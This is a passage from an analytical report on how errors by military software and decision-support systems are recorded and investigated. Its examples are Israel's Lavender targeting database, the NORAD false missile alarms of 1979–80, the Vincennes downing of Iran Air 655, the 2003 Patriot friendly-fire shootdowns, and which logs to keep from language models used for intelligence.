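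The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine each target independently. A database can hold scores produced by a model, so part of this disagreement may be about wording. The disagreement over human checks is factual, because the reported 20 seconds is too short for an independent examination.

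### What a 10 per cent error rate measures

The figure is the share of marked people whom reviewers considered wrongly marked. Applied to the whole list, that share is 3,700 people. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the sample was only a few hundred people. If the sample was 300 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the whole list.

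The definition of a valid target could change the result far more. Hamas governed Gaza, so people affiliated with it included clerks and police officers as well as fighters. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats members of a non-state armed group as targetable only if their continuous function is to fight. Other civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some governments, including the US government, accept a wider test based on membership.

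In the same sample of 300, reviewers found 30 people with no link to Hamas. If another 60 had a link but no combat role, the error rate would depend on who counts as a valid target. It would be 10 per cent if affiliation is enough, but 30 per cent, or about 11,000 people on the full list, if only fighters count. The software's output would be the same in both cases. This is a practical concern because one of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry whom he did not regard as militants.

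The check may also have missed errors because reviewers had no list of Gaza's true militants to compare with Lavender's. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, both could have misidentified a man who had inherited a militant's phone.

The rate also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew their sample. Abraham's sources said the army changed the threshold when it wanted more or fewer targets. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, and a larger share of them will normally be wrongly marked.

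The figure also does not measure civilian harm. If the army correctly identified a junior militant and bombed his home, the case would have counted as a success in the check even if the strike killed his whole family. To judge the software fairly, we would also need the error rate of analysts working without it, which the investigation does not give.

### Later evidence on Lavender

A week or so after Abraham's article, The Guardian's *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024) described a lecture from the previous year. The speaker, who led data science and AI at the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, said the unit had used machine learning to find new targets in Gaza in 2021. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes the military's denial hard to accept as worded, although it does not show how the army used Lavender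 after October 2023.

In *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024), Human Rights Watch concluded from public material, including the officer's lecture, that Lavender probably used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers train a model on known members of a group and a large population of unknown status, without a set of confirmed non-members. They therefore cannot use the training data to measure directly how often the model marks innocent people.

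A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported the officers' account of the rules for strikes. It found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of about 47,000 named militants. As of May that year, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists calculated that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The military called their figures incorrect.

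That proportion is probably too high, because it counts militants Israel had not identified as civilians. It is also weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy, since the total includes bystanders and people killed in strikes that did not involve the system. To test the 10 per cent figure, an investigator would need the list of people Lavender marked, the date and score for each, and an independent judgement of what each person did.

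### What civilian-harm records contain

Neither case produced a public record designed to show what the software did. The main records of civilian harm serve other purposes:

| Record | What it contains | Field for AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| US military assessments of individual claims | Whether US forces struck the place, and whether they probably harmed civilians | No standard public field |
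| Pentagon's annual report to Congress | Date, place and type of operation, with estimated civilian and enemy casualties | Not among the items the law lists |
| Airwars, a London-based monitoring group | Local reports, location, suspected attacker, range of deaths, names of victims where known, strength of the evidence | No standard public field |

The American assessments begin with a claim of harm, which may come from the military, a journalist or a monitoring group. Staff compare the claim with strike records and decide whether it is more likely than not that US forces harmed civilians. This process can miss many deaths. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated at least 8,000.

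The assessments are even weaker on causes. Azmat Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), an investigation for The New York Times, drew on more than 1,300 assessments and on visits to strike sites. The military had found misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and these accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. A new field for recording AI involvement would depend on the same staff recognising that they had struck the wrong target.

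The annual report to Congress is meant to list operations that killed or injured civilians, or that the Pentagon reasonably suspects did. By law, the report covering 2026 would be due on 1 May 2027. An entry for Minab could meet the legal requirements by giving the date, place and casualties, without mentioning Maven or the age of the target data.

The American system is also short of staff. The cuts that removed civilian-harm specialists from targeting left fewer than 20 across the affected teams. The programme that was cut was also responsible for improving how the Pentagon investigates civilian harm and learns from it. An inspector general's report found that the military no longer had the staff, tools or infrastructure to comply with two federal laws on civilian harm. Centcom held a symposium on the subject in October and says it is working to improve, but its team has lost nine people.

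Israel's military has a fact-finding body that examines exceptional incidents and passes its findings to military lawyers. It publishes summaries of selected cases. These summaries can explain why a particular strike went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for Lavender.

Airwars does not depend on the Pentagon's staffing, and its archive preserves local evidence that an armed force may never collect. But its researchers work from what people saw and filmed on the ground. This evidence does not show how the attacker chose the target, so if Airwars added a field for AI use, researchers would have to leave it blank in most entries.

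Only the armed force can fill that gap. It could note on its assessment form which software had handled the target, whether that software had nominated, ranked or only displayed it, and when someone had last compared the target record with current imagery. For Minab, that date would have mattered even if investigators never agreed on Maven's share of the blame.

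## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Military error records are usually secret, but some from the North American missile-warning system are public. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, counted the conferences its officers held when something looked like a launch, and the yearly figures are available for 1977 to 1983. Its computers predate modern AI, but they served as a decision support system for people who had minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack had begun.

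Two false alarms in June 1980 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to send two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains how the system worked and what had gone wrong. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined the causes and repairs in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

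### Three levels of conference

Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile engine, and ground radars later tracked the missile. Because the two methods rely on different physical effects, something that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. Four command posts shared the results: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland.

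When the data were threatening or ambiguous, the command posts could hold three kinds of conference:

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the four posts compare what they see. It ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America.
- **Threat assessment conference.** More senior people join, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces take first steps to survive an attack.
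- **Missile attack conference.** All senior personnel join, including the President. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened one.

The level of conference gives a rough measure of how far an alarm got, which most lists of near misses lack.

### The yearly counts

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, published these figures from NORAD:

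| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater attribute all 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to real physical events that the sensors detected or to changes in the sensors' set-up. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the total of nearly 18,000 routine conferences as a count of false alarms.

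The other two columns total 999 and 6, and researchers have disagreed over which of them to treat as the count of false alarms. Marsh uses only the threat assessment conferences and criticises two earlier modellers, Sennott and Crissey, for using the conferences on possible threats. The choice changes the apparent frequency of false alarms by a factor of more than 160. It therefore matters for probability models of accidental war built with such data, including Marsh's and the later ones in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

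Neither column matches the definition of a near miss, which requires an error. Hart and Goldwater give the causes of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980:

- On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine.
- On 9 November 1979, simulated data entered NORAD's computers.
- On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise.
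- On 3 June 1980, a chip failed.

The missiles in March were real, but the projected impact area of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). That looks more like uncertainty early in a flight than an error. Odom's account also contradicts Marsh's statement that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases.

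The same column leaves out some genuine errors. The chip that failed on 3 June also sent false warnings on 28 May and 6 June. GAO lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference, probably by mistake. According to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept the alarm below that level, and NORAD's total of two such conferences for 1980 is consistent with this.

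A bigger gap is that before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages that its own computers and communications equipment produced. Its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. Although the log counted meetings well, it therefore counted poorly the faults most like a decision support error.

Trends in the table are also hard to interpret. Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years, but Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The zeros after 1980 may reflect a change in how NORAD handled warnings. Marsh says that by 1985, if the sensor site could not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably look for a computer failure before calling a threat assessment conference. An event that was counted in 1980 could therefore have gone uncounted in 1983. False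 events had not stopped, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony to Congress in 1985.

### 9 November 1979: exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

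Papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) indicate that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulation crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Four months after the false alarm, he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* instead repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

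Ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, which carried neither the President nor the defense secretary. Missile bases went on a low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

Officers resolved the alarm by reviewing the raw satellite data and contacting the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Gulf News reports that this took six minutes. NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. They had an obvious interest in saying so, though it may be true.

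The best-known story about the alarm is much less certain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote in his memoirs that Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a telephone call at three in the morning. In Gates's account, Odom reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other systems showed nothing.

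Gates got this story from Brzezinski, and neither of its numbers matches the 1,400 on the screens. The story may have merged several events. Odom himself received a call at four in the morning on 3 October about a single missile off Oregon, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and the alarm of 3 June 1980 also came in the middle of the night.

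The Soviet Union learned of the false alert at the latest when American newspapers broke the story. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser who thought the reply gratuitously insulting, told his colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

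After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate $16 million test facility so that staff no longer had to test software on the live system. NORAD had recommended a separate test computer before the alarm, but its request had failed for lack of funds.

### 3 and 6 June 1980: the failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because aircraft still on the ground would not survive an attack.

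The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then SAC's screens showed land-based Soviet missiles, and after another interval the Pentagon's showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater found from interviews that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons:

1. The sensors had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
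3. Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. Judging this alarm only by the level of conference would overstate the danger.

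The fault was in a device that put NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the false warnings because they had no display of what their system was sending.

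After the false alarm on 3 June, engineers changed the computer program to detect the error if it recurred. On the afternoon of 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce and find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the new check did not identify the error immediately. Some SAC crews started their engines again.

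The later repairs went further:

- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that went into it.
- NORAD's command post got a display of its own outgoing messages and an alarm for any active missile warning.
- Line checks no longer used the attack-warning format.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data direct from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

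Each change added a barrier or made an existing one more independent, but nobody could promise that the changes would be enough. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that remark. Brown also said that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

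A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, confirmed the event in the 1990s, but outsiders know about those minutes mostly from Petrov's interviews. Petrov told The Washington Post in 1999 that he had distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles. He also recalled being reprimanded for not filling in the duty log during the alarm.

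Unlike NORAD's yearly totals, his testimony records the reasoning of the person at the screen. But no public Soviet log allows anyone to check his memory of the times and messages, or to count earlier false alarms from the same satellites. The public record also does not establish what his superiors would have done if he had reported the warning as a real attack, though Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that data from a single system could never have led to a decision to launch.

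A single famous story is weak evidence of how often such incidents happened. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, supposes that the Soviet side had as many mishaps as the American side, and that many American ones remain hidden because people wanted to avoid blame. It is plausible that some American mishaps remain hidden for that reason, but the claim of equal numbers is a guess, since a newer satellite system might well have produced more false alarms and a different alert policy might have made each one less dangerous.

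Lists of close calls have the same weakness. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, describes thirteen cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, including the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 and crises such as the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. The list is useful for studying how people prevented disaster, and the researchers stress how often individual judgement did so. It can't show how frequently close calls happen, because the researchers chose cases from whatever documents and testimony had come out, and because it combines different kinds of events, such as computer errors and wartime nuclear threats.

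### Whether the safeguards were weak or worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognised the machine's error and prevented any irrevocable act. They considered starting the bombers' engines prudent and many decisions away from an attack. Brown likewise assured Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. A more recent opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, uses the Senate findings to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. It notes that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

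In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will produce from time to time however careful their operators are. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argues that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided learning from them by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

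GAO's language is closer to Sagan's. Its auditors wrote in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and its 1985 testimony described American forces as "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But the 1981 audit was mainly about buying and managing computers, and it does not explain how such a crisis would have unfolded.

Part of the dispute is about how close the alarms came to causing a nuclear launch, which depends partly on whether the final check was independent of the fault. In June 1980 it largely was, because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, bypassing the failed chip. Hart and Goldwater therefore have good grounds for saying that the United States was not close to launching. Evidence that officers had dismissed the warning on a hunch, or that the false data had also reached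 the direct displays, would have suggested that a launch was closer.

It is less clear that the check would work under worse conditions. Marsh estimated that a second type of sensor would confirm a submarine missile launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes into the flight, leaving the President about two and a half minutes to respond at best and none at worst. The six minutes that officers reportedly needed in November 1979 would have used up much of the time available. NORAD could test the optimistic reading by publishing how long officers took to settle each of the 999 possible threats. If they nearly always finished with several minutes to spare, including during international crises, the safeguards were strong. A few cases that ran close to the limit would support Sagan. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tensions in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the beginning, so the best-documented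 alarms reveal little about how the check would work in a crisis.

The events between the alarms are better evidence of whether the organisation learned. No fighters took off in June 1980, which suggests that NORAD had become more careful since November. But money for a separate test computer came only after simulated data had reached the live screens. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but these did not cover the line-check messages that failed in June. The first repair to those messages did not prevent the fault from recurring within three days. The officials' confidence would look justified if later faults had all been new and officers had caught each one earlier. On the published record of these seven months, Sagan's argument is stronger on this point.

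## Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 ended without a shot because officers could compare several sources before acting. Air-defence crews often have less time, and some have fired. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Governments published inquiries into both cases, but only the Vincennes inquiry set out the machine's record second by second, and that record contradicted much of what the crew remembered.

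### What the tapes recorded

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, while the crew judges what the aircraft are. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. A naval laboratory in Virginia had the ship's data tapes within three days.

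Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. About seven minutes after the ship's radar detected the Airbus, two of the ship's missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or recalled |
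|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots, according to two operators |
| Transponder | One code, in a mode that all aircraft can use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, 3.35 nautical miles from its centre line | Turning into an attack position |

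The evidence that the airliner was climbing is very strong. The Vincennes's radar and the airliner's transponder both registered the climb, and sailors on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw it too. In recorded radio warnings to the airliner, the Vincennes's operators read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet.

Without the tapes, the crew's version might have been believed for much longer. The ship reported that day that the plane was at 7,800 feet and descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the plane had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. Testimony from the Sides would still have raised doubts,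 but investigators would have had to choose between two crews' memories.

### How the crew came to see an attacker

The error began when an operator selected the airliner on his screen and used a separate device to read its transponder code. The device didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so for almost 90 seconds it kept receiving signals from near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, as atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, although the military code never appeared in Aegis's main track data.

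The crew had reasons to believe him. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July weekend. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the contact remained labeled an F-14.

The display made a false altitude report hard to catch. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To check altitude, an officer had to look down at a small readout on his own console. When the airliner was 12 to 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. He worried that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, so he repeated his warnings whenever the voice circuit was clear. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a readout directly in front of him but relied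 on the reports because, he later said, "I had no reason to doubt them."

Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment to the floor. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the petty officer may have confused altitude with range, or called out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Stricter phrasing on the circuit might prevent that mistake, whereas guarding against scenario fulfillment would require a second person to check the readout.

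The tapes do not show which explanation is right, because the report does not list the internal voice circuit among those recorded. They do show that a console briefly displayed another aircraft, about 110 miles away, under a track number that the airliner had held minutes earlier. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the two operators wrongly remembered. This may be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers in the data link between ships. But without a log of which track each console had selected, nobody could even suggest that the operators had read the wrong aircraft's speed.

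### What the tapes left open

Investigators could not extract data from the display consoles of the three key officers: Rogers, his air-warfare adviser and the officer running the gunboat fight. The tapes therefore show what information was available to them, but not what was on their screens.

The tapes also do not show how much the false altitude influenced the decision to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. The timeline supports both views. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and held back, which suggests that he was still undecided when the false reports began, 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. But by then the aircraft was also nearing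 10 miles, the range at which he believed his defences became less effective.

This is the same attribution problem as at Minab, although the record is far better. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from the ship's system. Fogarty also found no negligence, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody faced discipline. Readers may reasonably distrust that verdict, because an American admiral was investigating American sailors without the airliner's flight recorder. Because the timeline was published, they can reject the verdict and still use the evidence.

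### The Patriot incidents

Patriot uses radar and a computer to identify incoming missiles and calculate how to intercept them. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In 2003 its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

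On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery fired and killed both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several barriers had failed together:

- **Classification.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
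- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Outside information.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
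- **The crew.** They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses. According to its public summary, Patriot misidentified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

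In a third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the Defense Science Board adds that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile site. The episode shows on a small scale how a machine's error can lead to escalation. The mistaken tracking looked hostile and prompted a deliberate attack, which between enemies might have led to further attacks.

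The American and British accounts of the Tornado's loss differ in emphasis. US Central Command said that a failed transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. On the same day, the British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more persuasive because it explains why a transponder failure was enough to get the aircraft shot down. Tighter criteria or a working link to headquarters might have saved it despite the fault.

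Less evidence has been published on the Patriot cases than on the Vincennes. British investigators had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, but their summary contains no timeline of what the battery's computer displayed. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

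### Trusting the machine, and overruling it

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the shootdowns to both human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes his warning that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes fully automatic in practice. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", which suggests that the training itself was at fault.

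On the Vincennes, though, people had plenty of control and the computer showed the correct altitude, but Rogers's adviser did not check it. The Patriot operators had instead trusted the computer when they should have doubted it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Requiring a person to make the decision helps only if that person can see the relevant data and has time to check it.

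### Sixty batteries and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board's summary is unusual in reporting exposure, the amount of activity in which errors could have occurred. The coalition deployed up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four other countries. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. This rate measures the danger to a pilot, although many flights may never have come near a battery. The batteries also engaged nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft. That rate measures how far a crew could trust an order to fire. It was so high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A system that mistook just one flight in 4,500 for a missile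 would have produced about as many false targets as real ones.

Neither figure includes near misses. The Register quotes an account of a Raytheon representative bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The summary does not give the number of times crews held fire on a friendly aircraft that Patriot had classified as a missile, which would show how much the human check helped.

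### Why earlier warnings did not lead to repair

The encrypted identification system that failed in 2003 had also performed poorly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

One plausible reason is that a silent transponder kills nobody in an exercise, so it looks like a nuisance. Responsibility was also divided. The Army operated Patriot, but the transponders were in aircraft belonging to other services and countries, and no one service or country could fix the whole system. The Tornado's loss was a much stronger warning, yet it did not prevent the F/A-18's loss 11 days later. The British findings came out more than a year after both losses, but a battery in the field needed a provisional warning within days, even if it was incomplete.

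There had been a warning in the Gulf before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. On 8 June 1988 another American warship, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and came dangerously close to another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. On 28 June the regional command sent its ships airline timetables for the first time. Flight 655 was listed, but it departed late on the day it was shot down, so the timetable was a poor guide.

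In May, the crew of the Vincennes had practised picking out attackers in crowded airspace, with 17 aircraft playing the enemy. They relied mainly on encrypted transponder replies to tell friends from attackers. An Iranian airliner could not send such a reply, so the exercise did not test the judgement that failed in July. Fogarty recommended exercises in which practice targets fly airliners' routes and send airliners' transponder codes.

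### What to log from a language model

An investigator looking into a chatbot's false report, such as the one about the Chinese cargo ship, would need an equivalent of the Vincennes tapes. Whatever logging duties legislators may impose, the 1988 inquiry suggests a practical minimum:

| Data to keep | What it would show | Nearest equivalent on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including hidden instructions and earlier turns | Whether the question was vague or invited the false answer | Log of buttons pressed |
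| Retrieved documents, saved as they stood | Whether any source supported the claim | Radar and transponder data |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the answer | Record of the automatic rules in force |
| Full output, including rejected answers | What the user received | Data sent to the consoles |
| Edits, with the name of each editor | Where a caveat disappeared or an error entered | None; spoken reports on an unrecorded circuit |
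| Time stamps from one clock | Who could have known what before each decision | The second-by-second timeline |
| Pages each reader opened | Whether a reviewer saw the source | Missing for the three key officers |

Such a chatbot log would contain only text, whereas the radar tape recorded measurements of a physical aircraft and so showed that the airliner was climbing. The log could show that no retrieved document mentioned nuclear components, but investigators would still need the manifest or an inspection to establish what was in the ship's hold.

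The output may also be impossible to reproduce. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a false claim once and a correct answer the next time. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how servers process requests can change the result. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, or someone may have updated its database. Investigators therefore need the original answer, saved when the user received it. If they ask the chatbot later why it made the claim, its explanation might have little to do with how it produced the first answer.

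Repeated runs can still show how often an error occurs, which the Vincennes tapes could not. Investigators could submit the same prompt 1,000 times, using the same model version and documents. If the false claim appeared 300 times, ordinary testing should have caught the fault. If it appeared once, testing would probably have missed it, and a check on the finished report would be the better remedy.

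These logs would contain any secrets the analyst typed in or the software retrieved, so an armed force would have to restrict access to them. It would also have to keep them long enough to investigate errors discovered late. A courier took the Vincennes's tapes off the ship within two days because an airliner had gone down and everyone knew an inquiry would follow. But a false intelligence report may look ordinary for months, and if the system deletes its logs after 30 days, they will be gone by the time someone finds the error.

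## Near-miss reporting in aviation and the armed services

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance into Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. News of the mistake stayed inside the company. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both flights among the events that led the United States to set up a national reporting system for near misses.

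### How NASA's system works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA took it over in April 1976.

NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats ASRS as the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run outside a regulator, largely because this independence earned reporters' trust. Regulators may also prefer not to hear about failures that reflect badly on their own work.

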